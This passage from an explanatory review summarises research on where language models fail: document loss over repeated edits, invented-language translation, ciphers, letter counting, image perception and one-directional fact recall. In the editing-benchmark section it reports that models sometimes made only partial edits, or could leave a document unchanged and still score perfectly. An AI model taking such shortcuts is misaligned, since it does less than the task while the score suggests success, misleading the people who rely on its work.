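The function sim compares the original with the returned version and gives a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means that nothing of substance has changed. For each domain, Laban and colleagues wrote a parser, a program that breaks a document into its parts so that they can be compared one by one. Counting changed characters would not work, because turning 200 g of butter into 800 g changes one character and ruins the recipe, while writing 0.2 kg instead of 200 g does no harm. For a recipe, ingredients and steps each make up 40% of the score and tips the other 20%. Laban and colleagues also tried using GPT 5.4 as a judge in place of the parsers.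 On the harder cases, where the two versions had similar lengths, its ratings accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in the parsers' scores.

In the main experiment, 19 models from six developers each performed ten round trips, or twenty edits, with each edit starting from the previous result. The prompt also included 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related documents that the edits did not require. On average, the models lost about half of the content. The three best lost between a fifth and a little over a quarter.

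Small losses are enough to produce such figures. If every edit keeps 99% of what it receives, twenty edits keep 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. The table compares this with the percentages that Laban and colleagues measured:

| Edits | 99% kept per edit | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude 4.6 Opus | GPT 5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.0 | 96.8 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| 10 | 90.4 | 86.6 | 79.5 | 79.4 |
| 20 | 81.8 | 80.9 | 73.1 | 71.5 |

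Over all twenty edits, Gemini kept an average of 98.9% per edit and GPT 5.4 kept 98.3%. That difference of about 0.6 percentage points per edit grew to more than nine points by the twentieth edit.

The measured curves fall faster than the calculated one at first and then flatten. If GPT 5.4 had lost the same share in every round trip as in the first, it would have kept 0.943¹⁰, or 56%, of the content after ten, instead of 71.5%. The curves probably flatten partly because later round trips often repeat earlier edits. In a separate experiment, GPT 5.4 kept 87% of the content when it repeated a single edit ten times, but 67% when the edits varied. The curve may therefore not flatten for people who keep asking for new kinds of edits. Even with repeated edits it did not level off, and GPT 5.4 kept less than 60% of the content after 100 edits.

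The averages are also a poor guide to any one document, because most round trips did little damage and a few did a great deal. Laban and colleagues call a drop of at least ten points in one round trip a critical failure, and such failures caused more than 80% of the total loss. By the twentieth edit, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55% of GPT 5.4's had included at least one critical failure. Outside these failures, Gemini lost only about three points per run. Finding no mistakes in the first few edits therefore gives little assurance about the next one.

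The type of damage depended on the model. For GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, the two weakest, over two thirds of the loss was missing content. For the Claude 4.6 models, about three quarters was content that was still there but wrong, which is harder to notice.

### Which documents suffer, and what helps

Models preserved Python code best. Seventeen of the 19 models kept at least 98% of it through all twenty edits, the level at which Laban and colleagues consider a model ready for unsupervised work. Python was the only one of the 52 domains in which most models reached that level, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached it in only 11. Earnings statements, music notation and textile patterns were among the worst preserved. Models generally preserved repetitive, tightly structured documents, such as descriptions of molecules and records of chess games, better than documents with a large vocabulary and little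 repetition.

The comparison between domains can't show whether the retrieval account is right, because other explanations also fit. Models have seen far more Python than weaving patterns, which is consistent with retrieval. But developers also train models on code with automatic tests that reward correct results, and a repetitive document is easier to reproduce whether or not a model has seen similar ones.

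Conversion failures account for only part of the loss. Using GPT 5.2, Laban and colleagues found that splitting, merging and classifying content throughout a document caused more damage than local changes to the text. To sort a ledger by type of expense, for example, a model must classify every entry, and it can misclassify one even if it copies them all perfectly.

Newer models improved scores the most. The November 2024 version of GPT 4o finished with 14.7%, while GPT 5.4, from March 2026, finished with 71.5%. The leading developers have since released stronger models, so the scores in the table are probably out of date.

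Four GPT models did worse when Laban and colleagues gave them a simple harness for reading files, writing files and running code. Their scores fell by an average of six points, though GPT 5.4 lost only three. The harness made them read two to five times as much text, and they often rewrote files by hand when they could have changed them with a program. GPT 5.4 used code for 45% of its edits, compared with 10% for the older GPT 4.1, so newer models may get more out of such tools. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a clarification by the same researchers, stresses that this harness does not represent commercial systems, which can check their own results and use software built for a particular format. The clarification gives no measurements of such systems.

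Simpler inputs helped more than the tools did. GPT 5.4 kept 91% of documents of about 1,000 tokens but only 60% of documents ten times as long. When Laban and colleagues included only the documents needed for the edits in the prompt, its score in the main experiment rose from 71.5% to 77.8%.

Laban and colleagues point out that a high score does not prove the edits were good, because a poor edit may be easy to reverse. A model told to split a ledger into ten files has less to put back together if it makes only two, and a model that leaves the document unchanged at both steps gets a perfect score. To see how often models took such shortcuts, the researchers had GPT 5.4 examine more than 12,000 edits. It classified 94% of them as attempts at the task, but 17% of all edits as only partial attempts. The scores may therefore overstate how well models edit. A low score also doesn't show whether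 the model made the mistake while changing the document or while changing it back.

The best models preserve most content through most edits, as the conversion account predicts. But the account doesn't explain the sudden large failures. The documents also resemble text that the models saw in training, so memory may have contributed to the successes.

### Translating between invented languages

To rule out memorised vocabulary, Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, invented pairs of languages. They put a complete description of both languages in the prompt and asked models to translate a sentence from one into the other. The description is a synchronous context-free grammar, a list of rules that build a sentence in both languages at the same time. Two of the rules in one of their grammars, slightly simplified,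 are:

verb phrase → ⟨verb object, object verb⟩
verb → ⟨rofxew, tuvrol⟩

The first rule puts the verb before its object in one language and after it in the other. The second rule is a dictionary entry. To translate "sirlob rofxew livhuj" (a name, a verb and another name), a model has to look up all three words and apply the word-order rules, one of which moves the subject to the end. The only correct answer is "vacfaq tuvrol zatpuj".

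Since each sentence has one correct translation, Petty and colleagues could count exact matches. They tested grammars with different numbers of rules, most of which were dictionary entries in the larger grammars. The percentages of exact matches were:

| Rules in the prompt | 57 | 117 | 837 | 4,037 | 8,037 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.7 | 97.9 | 91.2 | 75.0 | 48.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5 | 94.6 | 57.5 | 8.3 | 1.3 |

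The results with small grammars are good evidence for the conversion account. No training text contained these words, so neither model could have remembered the translations. Earlier research had cast doubt on whether models can translate from grammatical rules. Researchers gave models a grammar book for Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua with hardly any written texts, and a follow-up study concluded that the models relied mainly on the book's example sentences. GPT-5 could work from the rules without examples, although Petty and colleagues' rules are much tidier than those of a real language, with one fixed counterpart for almost every word.

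Longer sentences were also harder. GPT-5 correctly translated 95.0% of the shortest sentences (around five words) but 73.4% of the longest (around 36 words). If each word carried the same small risk of error, 95% on the short sentences would imply about 71% on the long ones, which is close to the actual result, though GPT-5 did worse than this predicts at lengths in between. Sentence length mattered less for GPT-5-mini, whose accuracy fell from 61.5% to 46.7%. It translated nearly everything correctly with the smallest grammars and almost nothing with the largest, so length could make less difference.

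A user might not notice the decline. With 8,037 rules, GPT-5 got fewer than half of the sentences exactly right, but its translations averaged 0.91 out of 1 on a standard measure of overlap with the correct translation, so most of the wrong ones were evidently close to right. The exact percentages depend on the particular grammars. In another experiment with the same word orders and almost the same number of rules, GPT-5 translated only 21% of the sentences correctly.

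Changing the word order between the languages made almost no difference to GPT-5's accuracy. Its most common errors were choosing the wrong word from the target language, leaving a word untranslated and omitting a word. It could rearrange a sentence by rule, but it had trouble finding one entry among thousands. These were failures to retrieve information from the prompt, whereas the retrieval account describes failures to retrieve information from the training text.

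The familiarity of the script still affected accuracy. When Petty and colleagues kept the grammar the same and changed only the script of the target language, GPT-5 did best with Latin letters, worse with Cyrillic and worse still with Hebrew. With Hebrew that included vowel marks, which is rare in ordinary text, it got no sentence exactly right, whatever the length of the sentence or the size of the grammar. Petty and colleagues suggest that models tend to produce sequences of characters similar to those in their training text, even when the prompt contains the exact word they need. The grading might also explain the zero score on even the easiest sentences, since the same vowel marks can be stored in different orders, which a strict comparison would count as errors. The retrieval account predicts that unfamiliar scripts would lower accuracy, but the conversion account could also explain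 this if the model reaches a correct result and then fails to write it out.

### Common and rare ciphers

Researchers can use ciphers to vary how familiar a conversion is while keeping its difficulty almost the same. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Decoding requires counting back the same number of places, so a person who can decode a shift of three can also decode a shift of two.

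In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and four colleagues argued that models trained to predict the next token should do better at tasks that are common in their training text. They tested this with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are by far the most common in web text, because tutorials use 1 as the simplest example, Julius Caesar used 3, and online forums use 13 to hide spoilers. The researchers encoded 100 sentences from a news site with each of the 25 possible shifts, then asked GPT-4 to decode them, with a prompt that stated the shift and gave an example.

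GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences encoded with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3, and at least half with a shift of 13. It decoded less than 3% with each of the other 22 shifts, including 2% with a shift of 2. GPT-4 could spell 99.9% of a list of 1,000 words, so poor spelling doesn't explain these failures. Its wrong answers could still be fluent English. For a sentence encoded with a shift of 8, the correct answer was "But this time, there may also be another reason," and GPT-4 answered "Say what you, think and then be silent."

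The same thing happened with Pig Latin, a children's game that moves the first consonants of a word to its end and adds "-ay". GPT-4 converted 39% of sentences correctly, but only 13% when the researchers replaced "-ay" with "-uv", a variant that is just as simple but that nobody uses.

These results favour the retrieval account. The conversion account could still be right if models can convert only between formats they have learned and GPT-4 had never learned the cipher with a shift of 2. But its defenders would then need a way to tell which formats a model has learned other than by seeing whether it succeeds. GPT-5 translated invented languages almost perfectly when the grammar was small, although no format could be less familiar than a language someone has just made up. However, the two models are about two years apart, and GPT-5 belongs to the generation that developers trained to reason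 in writing before answering.

*Embers of Autoregression* also predicted that models would be more accurate when the correct answer is a likely piece of text. When the correct letter is uncertain, a model will tend to choose a letter that makes a familiar word. In an example from *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o had to decode the meaningless string "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3. The correct answer is "rakibo zlmqwe", but GPT-4o wrote "ranker zlmqwe". It decoded the second word correctly but got only the first two letters of the first word right, producing an English word instead.

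### The same test on reasoning models

A model that writes out its steps can decode text one letter at a time. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) uses shift ciphers partly because each letter is an independent step. Written steps don't guarantee a perfect answer, because errors add up across letters as they do across edits.

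McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show ...*, repeated the shift-cipher test on OpenAI's reasoning model o1. On ordinary sentences, o1 decoded the common shift of 13 and the rare shift of 12 about equally well, whereas GPT-4 had done much better on the common shift. However, o1 used far more tokens on the rare shift.

The gap reappeared when the sentences became less likely. The researchers made some sentences by replacing words, as in "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?", and others by also shuffling the words. On both kinds, o1 did better with the common shift. Accuracy on the cipher task also depended heavily on how likely the answer was, ranging from 92% for the most likely sentences to 47% for the least likely.

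Training a model to reason thus made its performance depend much less on how common the task is, but performance still depended strongly on how likely the answer is. This fits a model that carries out a general procedure but favors familiar text wherever a step is uncertain. Retrieval alone explains the results less well, because a model that only recalled solved examples should have done much worse on ordinary sentences with the rare shift. McCoy and colleagues could not see o1's chain of thought, so they could not tell whether the errors arose while it was decoding the letters or choosing between possible answers.

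Harder ciphers were still a problem for reasoning models in 2025. *CipherBank* (2025) tested models including OpenAI's o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on several types of cipher. All the models made many errors on names, which are hard to guess from context. They also often failed to follow the procedure for the Vigenère cipher, in which the shift changes from letter to letter. One wrong answer was a typical placeholder address, beginning "123 Main St, Apt 4B, New York".

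The models in these cipher tests are all old by now, and similar failures have since faded. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, tested 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026 to see whether published findings about language models still held. Poor arithmetic in unusual number bases, another rare version of a common task, was among the failures that had largely disappeared in the newer models. The difference between common and rare shifts may have largely disappeared too, at least for ordinary sentences. As McCoy and colleagues suggested, a model that still has this problem can avoid it if it can run code, because a short Python program decodes every shift equally well, whether or not the message makes sense.

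## Reading letters and images

Some failures begin before a model computes anything, because its input arrives in units that hide the details a question is about. The best-known example is counting the Rs in "strawberry". Even the largest models used to answer two instead of three. GPT-4 received the word's ten letters as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry". *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) lists how GPT-4's tokeniser splits variants of the word. In capitals after a quotation mark, it becomes "'S", "TR", "AW", "B" and "ERRY", and the listed variants use 22 different tokens in all. The model's learned vector for "berry" does not necessarily reflect its two Rs, and the model has to learn the spelling of "ERRY" separately from that of "berry".

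### Why the letters are still recoverable

Cutting a word into tokens does not destroy its letters. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, gives a short proof. If a text consists of the tokens z₁ to zₙ joined end to end, and #ₐ stands for the number of times the letter a occurs, then

#ₐ(z₁z₂…zₙ) = #ₐ(z₁) + #ₐ(z₂) + … + #ₐ(zₙ)

because every occurrence lies inside exactly one token. "Str" has one R, "aw" has none and "berry" has two, which makes three. Since the vocabulary is finite, a model could store a count of each letter for every token and add the counts up. For 100,000 tokens and 26 letters, that is 2.6 million small numbers, which is little for a model with billions of parameters. The proof shows that exact counting is possible, not that any model does it this way. Other questions need more than a sum. To name the seventh letter of "strawberry", a model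 also has to know the order of the tokens and the length of each.

Models pick up spelling, although they rarely see a token next to its letters. In *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, Sato and Sasano (2026) used a probe to predict from a token's vector whether the token contains a given letter. They matched the lengths of tokens with and without the letter, because longer tokens are more likely to contain it. Guessing would be right half the time, while the probe was right 84.0% of the time for GPT-J and 75.5% for GPT-2, both old models.

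Researchers trained a small model on altered text to find out how models learn which letters their tokens contain. A probe for this knowledge was 66.7% accurate when the model was trained on ordinary text. When they replaced each token with its own random string throughout the text, accuracy fell to 53.8%. Much of the knowledge therefore depends on links between spelling and meaning, such as those between "dream" and "dreaming". When they instead replaced every letter at random, so that no real words remained, accuracy was still 58.2%. The tokeniser's merging rules affect which tokens can follow each other, so the order of tokens alone gives some information about their letters.

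### Why models miscounted anyway

If models know much of a word's spelling, they may miscount its letters because they never work out the number or because they fail to express it. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with two to nine billion parameters. They used prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" and took the next token as the answer, so the model had a single forward pass to count. The right answer was one, two or three equally often, and the models were right about a third of the time, no better than guessing. Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered one, while Llama models spread their answers evenly.

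Probes nevertheless recovered the right count from the word's last token more than 80% of the time in most layers. Datta and colleagues then used the logit lens to compare the probability of the model's answer with that of the right answer. The gap between the two widened near the end of the network. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last layer's attention heads added 9 percentage points to the gap and its feed-forward units added another 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all of the widening came from the last feed-forward units (7.5 points). They conclude that models encode the count early and that late layers suppress it in favour of a habit such as answering "one". They saw the same pattern in the larger models and in versions trained to follow instructions, which were right about 40% of the time.

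This resembles the translations that Bafna and colleagues found in the middle layers but not in the output. However, the logit-lens averages come only from prompts that the model got wrong, so the wrong answer has to end up ahead. Patching gave some causal support by showing that one attention head in the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B made the right answer less likely. The probe results have a different weakness. A word with three Es is usually long, so a probe that detects only length will beat chance. Datta and colleagues tested the probes on words that were not used in training, which rules out memorisation but not this shortcut.

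Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, showed how much the shortcut can matter. They probed 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on eleven letter tasks and compared each probe with simple predictors that used only the letter in question and properties of the word, such as its length and which letters it contains. In the first version of their counting task, the probe beat these predictors in only two of the 16 models. After they rebuilt the task so that length, repeated letters and the choice of letter no longer helped predict the answer, the probe beat the predictors in 14 models, by up to 26 percentage points. The vectors do carry information about counts, but a raw probe accuracy of 80% may overstate how much.

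They mainly wanted to separate what a model stores about a word from what it produces when asked. They first probed the word's own tokens in the neutral sentence "The word 'cat' appears in this sentence." Then they probed the last position of a prompt such as "The last letter of the word 'cat' is". In the neutral sentence, the probe identified the first, last and most frequent letters better than the simple predictors did in all 16 models. About 70% of this signal was already in the token vectors before the first layer, and the signal did not reliably grow with model size.

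Asking the question added a second signal at the answer position. For four tasks, including those on the last letter and the most frequent letter, this signal grew with model size, but only in the later layers. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, had less information about the last letter at the answer position than in the word's own tokens (26 versus 31 points above the simple predictors), while Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, had more (43 versus 34).

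Larger models thus seem to differ from smaller ones less in what they store about spelling than in how they use it when asked. Acharya and colleagues used only probes, so they cannot say whether the late signal comes from computing the answer, gathering information from several tokens, or changing the format so that a probe can read the answer more easily. The signal also doesn't explain why larger models count better, because it didn't grow significantly on the rebuilt counting tasks. On those tasks, the probes were 10 to 15 points more accurate than the models' own answers at every size. That gap is consistent with models failing to express part of what they encode, but the probes had hundreds of labelled examples and the models had three.

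### Remedies for letter errors

The simplest remedy is to have the model spell the word out before counting, so that each letter becomes a separate token. The version of GPT-4 used in the cipher tests could already spell nearly every word correctly, so this first step is usually reliable. Boman proposes testing whether the answer depends on the written letters by inserting a correct or deliberately corrupted spelling, but reports no results yet.

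To show a model the letters in a word, it is better to spell out only that word, because spelling out the entire prompt can make the model less accurate. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, gave models whole questions as single-character tokens. On a set of easy questions, accuracy fell by only 3.5 percentage points for Gemma-2-9B but by 35.8 for Llama-3.2-3B. The models pieced the characters back together into words, and accuracy fell when Yang and colleagues removed the recovered words from the models' internal vectors.

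Longer reasoning helps less evenly. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on tasks that included counting the letters in a word. Without reasoning, the Qwen3.5 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters counted correctly 69.8%, 88.0% and 95.8% of the time. Across the models, accuracy on English words fell from 97.7% for words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. With reasoning, accuracy fell from 100% to 75% between the same two groups.

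Words with more tokens are also longer, so those figures don't isolate the effect of tokenisation. Comparing English with random strings of the same lengths isolates it better, because tokenisers cut random strings into smaller pieces, averaging 1.9 characters instead of 3.2. Accuracy clearly differed in 25 comparisons, and the random strings were easier in 23 of them. If unfamiliar text were the main problem, English should have been easier.

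Reasoning lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy at recognizing palindromes from 95.2% to 88.6% when the prompt included four examples, but raised it from 91.9% to 95.5% when the prompt included none. No model could reliably copy the text between two given character positions in a document of 200 to 500 words. The best model reached 6.75% accuracy with four examples, and no other exceeded 0.5%. This task requires counting thousands of characters exactly, and Larni and colleagues recommend leaving it to a program.

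Developers can also change the model's input. Rabe and colleagues average each token's usual vector with one that represents its spelling:

e = ½ (e_token + e_spelling)

The second vector is a scaled sum of learned vectors for the token's first 16 bytes, the units in which computers store text, each adjusted for its position in the token. The experiment compared two models with about 800 million parameters, trained on the same text with and without this second vector. Adding it raised accuracy at counting letters from 12.6% to 27.4%, and at naming the letter in a given position from 10.3% to 16.2%. Neither model reversed any word correctly, and both tended to write the word forwards. Even with the spelling built into its input, the better model still had to learn what to do with the letters, and both models were very small by current standards.

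Byte-level models read text as bytes instead of tokens from a large vocabulary. Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) converted the token-based Olmo 3, with seven billion parameters, into a byte-level model called Bolmo. Its score on CUTE, a test of spelling and letter manipulation, rose from 56.9 to 78.6. But three earlier byte-level models had scored only 50.8 to 54.2, so access to letters is not enough on its own. Bolmo had also trained on exercises in the style of the test, but these don't explain the whole gain, because Bolmo still outscored Olmo 3 after Olmo 3 was trained further on the same data.

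The main drawback of bytes is that they make text longer. In *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (Marathe, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026), one-billion-parameter models took about five to six times as much computation to process the same text with bytes as with tokens. Byte-level models did worse than token-based ones on small training budgets and better on large ones. These comparisons used general benchmarks, not letter tasks.

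Newer models have largely stopped making letter-counting errors, even though they have not switched to reading text as bytes. According to Minixhofer and colleagues, all leading models still used tokens made of words or word fragments at the end of 2025. Some of the progress may have been narrow, since Rabe and colleagues found that recent models that answered the "strawberry" question correctly could still get small variants of it wrong.

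### How images reach the model

A model that accepts images also receives them in units, called visual tokens. These are vectors that a separate network, the vision encoder, produces from patches of the image. The language model processes them along with the question. They do not come from a fixed vocabulary, and their number depends on the model's design. Models in the InternVL family cut an image into at most twelve tiles with 256 visual tokens each. QwenVL models resize the image and make one visual token from every four patches.

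Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, gave the QwenVL and InternVL model families the same images at different resolutions. From the 224-pixel setting to the 2,048-pixel setting, QwenVL's number of visual tokens grew at least 34-fold, but InternVL's number of tiles stayed the same for 70% of the questions. A higher-resolution image may therefore give a model little additional visual input.

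### Image questions that scale does not fix

Zhao and colleagues tested 26 models from these families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters in the language part, on four sets of multiple-choice questions about detailed images. They described the share of wrong answers, L, with the formula

L(N, R) = e∞ + A/N^α + B/R^β

where N is the number of parameters in the language part, R is the number of visual tokens, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it receives more visual tokens. The remaining term, e∞, is the error floor, which is the error that the formula predicts for an unlimited model with unlimited visual tokens.

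When Zhao and colleagues fitted the formula separately to perception and reasoning questions, the fitted floor was 1% or less in 72% of the perception fits and 53% of the reasoning fits. That would suggest enough scale removes most errors.

The results for individual questions are less promising. Zhao and colleagues followed each question through all the sizes and resolutions of a model series, which gave 19,890 records. The models were right more than 90% of the time on average in 20.0% of the records, and less than 20% of the time in 30.7%. Zhao and colleagues describe this last group as the "about a third" of questions that stay wrong at every scale, but the threshold is an average, so some models did occasionally get them right. The probability of the right option rose by 0.014 in this group between the quarter of settings with the least computation and the quarter with the most. It rose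 by 0.239 in the middle group, which made up 49.4% of the records.

A floor near zero and a large group of unsolved questions can coexist because the floor is an extrapolation from average error. Suppose that 30% of questions never improve and that errors on the rest fall with the square root of model size. The true floor is then 30%. A different curve with a floor of zero gives almost the same errors over the sizes that anyone has tested:

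| Billions of parameters | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error with a 30% floor: 30 + 30/N^0.5 | 60.0% | 45.0% | 37.5% | 33.8% |
| Error with no floor: 58/N^0.138 | 58.0% | 47.9% | 39.6% | 32.7% |

The two curves differ by at most three percentage points in this range, which is less than the typical gap of about four points between the errors that Zhao and colleagues measured and their fitted values. In at least half of their fits for each type of question, the fitted floor was 0.1%, the lowest value the procedure allowed. Changes in opposite directions also cancel out in averages. Among the records with the lowest accuracy, the probability of the right answer rose by more than 0.05 in 32.1% and fell by more than that in 27.8%.

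The fitted floors depended more on the skill a question required than on the type of scene pictured. When Zhao and colleagues sorted the questions by both, skill accounted for 37% of the variation in the floors and scene type for 8%. Most floors for reading text and identifying objects were at the lowest possible value. The highest floor, 78%, was for reasoning about scenes in aerial and satellite images.

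These results cover model size and visual tokens, but not better training data, longer reasoning or tools. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and are smaller than today's leading ones. Some questions may also have wrong answers in the key, which scaling would not fix. The results are therefore stronger evidence that unsolved questions exist than of their exact share, and newer models may well solve many of them.

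### Why images have improved less than letters

The leading models of 2026 see some things very well. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* reports that all six frontier models in its September 2026 comparison did well at recognising objects, counting them and reading text, and less uniformly well at visual reasoning. In *FlowBench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94.2% of questions about how objects in a scene relate to each other, such as which is closer, while people answered 87.2% correctly. (The people and the models answered different subsets, so the comparison is rough.)

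Models still fail at other visual tasks. In one picture from *HumanSightBench* (2026), a person's head faces the camera but the eyes look to the left. GPT-6 Astra and three other models each answered, in all three attempts, that the person was looking at the observer. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) consists of tasks that require scanning a picture systematically, such as counting separate regions. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85 (10.6%), while three people averaged 96.1%. Newer models have come out since, but Kelly and colleagues still attribute about three quarters of the wrong answers in their November 2026 test to errors in visual perception.

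Errors with letters are probably easier to fix than errors with images, because a token's spelling never changes. A model can learn the spelling once, then write the letters out and work on them as ordinary text. A patch of an image has no fixed content to memorise. The model can describe the image in words before it answers, but more writing will not recover a detail that the visual tokens have lost or the model has misread. Zooming in can recover it, because it produces new visual tokens.

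The type of input is only part of the explanation. Models of modest size read text in images well, but they almost never find a passage in plain text from its character positions alone. Counting regions and finding text by character position both require exact tracking across a large input, unlike recognising a word or an object. That requirement is a plausible explanation, but no experiment has yet varied it while keeping everything else the same.

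## Recalling stored facts

When a question doesn't contain its own answer, a model that cannot search has to recall the answer from its parameters. For example, to answer "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?", it has to supply the name Mary Lee Pfeiffer. It may fail because it never stored the fact during training, or because it stored the fact but cannot retrieve it from that question.

### How a model stores a fact and reads it out

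In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on biographies of fictitious people. Each person had a name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer, and no attribute could be worked out from the others. The test sentences used new wordings, so remembering a training sentence was not enough.

The model first learned general frequencies, such as how common each birthplace was. Its accuracy about individuals then stayed near zero for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people. It began to link people with their own attributes only after this plateau.

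During the plateau, the model was developing the attention that recall depends on. Zucchet and colleagues showed this by training a new model from scratch with attention patterns copied from after the plateau in an earlier run. The new model had no plateau. Their explanation is that training corrects the weights behind each wrong prediction, but the correction for a wrong birthplace is spread over irrelevant words until attention connects the answer to the name. The correction then reaches the name, where the model stores the fact.

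Earlier research describes how a trained model recalls a fact about a person. An early attention layer gathers the parts of the person's name at its last token. The feed-forward units at that position then act as a look-up table, in which neurons that respond to the name add what the model has stored about the person to the residual stream. A later attention layer selects the requested attribute and moves it to where the answer begins.

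*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) tested the last two steps. When attention extracted the right attribute, that attribute ranked first in attention's output but only about 1,000th, on average, in the name's vector. Attention was therefore selecting the attribute rather than passing on whatever ranked highest. Replacing the name's vector with its version from an early layer, before the feed-forward units had added much to it, reduced successful extractions by up to half.

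To recall a fact, a model needs a stored association, an input that activates it, and attention that picks out the right part. A question that leaves out the subject's name may not activate the association, even if the model has stored it.

### Facts that models recall in only one direction

*The Reversal Curse* (2023) showed that whether a model recalls a fact can depend on which half of the fact the question supplies. The study fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained the finished model further) on 30 invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*, each worded in 30 ways. When the training sentences put the description before the name, GPT-3 gave the right name for 96.7% of new questions that contained the description. When it had to produce the description from the name, it was right 0.1% of the time. For facts with the name first, accuracy was 50.0% in the trained direction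 and 0.0% in the other, where the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. Using larger models, adding paraphrases and including extra facts in both orders did not help.

The researchers then asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It answered correctly 79% of the time, which yielded 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When given the parent in each pair, it named the child only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. This test is less conclusive than the first because the order of the facts in GPT-4's training text is unknown, and its privacy training may have made it decline some questions. However, Llama-1 models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

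The same models easily reverse a fact when it is in the prompt, probably because of how attention works. Suppose the prompt contains the statement "Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*" and then the question "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?" Attention can match the title in the question to the title in the statement and copy the name near it. The name and the title are both present as vectors, so the model doesn't need a stored link from the title to the name.

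Multiple-choice questions also present both halves, but don't say which belong together. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned six models on similar invented facts and asked for the name that went with a description. Guessing among the four options would be right 25% of the time. The table gives the range of scores across the models:

| Order in the training text | Free answer | Multiple choice |
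|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
| Description, then name | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% |

The first row shows that a model may recognise an answer it cannot produce. The second row is stranger, since the models could answer open questions but did no better than chance when the right name was among the options. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to start from names. When they told the models to write down a relevant fact first, most of the facts began with a name, even when the question gave the description. Starting there doesn't help a model that has learned only to get from a description to a name. One Llama 2 model attached the description of Hawthorne to another person on the list.

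### Why training in one direction leaves the other unchanged

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, analysed a model simple enough to solve on paper. It reads one token x and scores each candidate y for the next token:

score(y | x) = xᵀΘy

Here x and y are the tokens' vectors and Θ is a square table of weights. In the simplest case, each vector has a 1 in its token's position and 0 everywhere else, so the formula picks out one entry of the table. The score for "Pfeiffer" after "Cruise" is Θ(Cruise, Pfeiffer), and the score for "Cruise" after "Pfeiffer" is a different entry, Θ(Pfeiffer, Cruise).

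Training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. For the pair "Cruise", "Pfeiffer", one training step of size η changes the two entries as follows:

Θ(Cruise, Pfeiffer) ← Θ(Cruise, Pfeiffer) + η(1 − p)
Θ(Pfeiffer, Cruise) ← Θ(Pfeiffer, Cruise)

where p is the current probability of "Pfeiffer" after "Cruise". The second entry doesn't change because it played no part in the prediction. However long training continues, the model learns nothing about what follows "Pfeiffer".

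Zhu and colleagues proved a more general version for random vectors with many dimensions, where the model is also trained on many other pairs in both orders. Even then, the error in the trained direction can become arbitrarily small while the probability of the reversed answer stays at or below about 2/m, where m is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. With 1,000 tokens, that limit is about 0.2%, twice the probability of guessing the answer at random. They found the same asymmetry in a one-layer transformer, under some assumptions, and in experiments with multi-layer transformers. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports a matching result for another simplified model, in which the weights for the reverse relation are exactly zero after training in one direction.

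Developers could train a model to learn both directions from every sentence, but some sentences don't make sense backwards. Zhu and colleagues point out that a model trained this way on "John is tall" might also learn to write "tall is John".

Two 2026 studies support the word-order explanation. In a controlled experiment, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that accuracy in the two directions became nearly identical once the training text contained both orders. The study ruled out the possibility that models simply fail to understand that one relation is the inverse of another. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that training models to predict hidden words from the text on both sides improved reversal, but the models' internal vectors appeared to store each direction as a separate entry.

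That is hard to explain with the world-model account, at least for isolated facts. If a language model had an internal model of who is related to whom, it could answer both questions from a single link between mother and son. The retrieval account fits better, because what a model can recall depends on the order of words in its training text.

### Comparing and inverting stored facts

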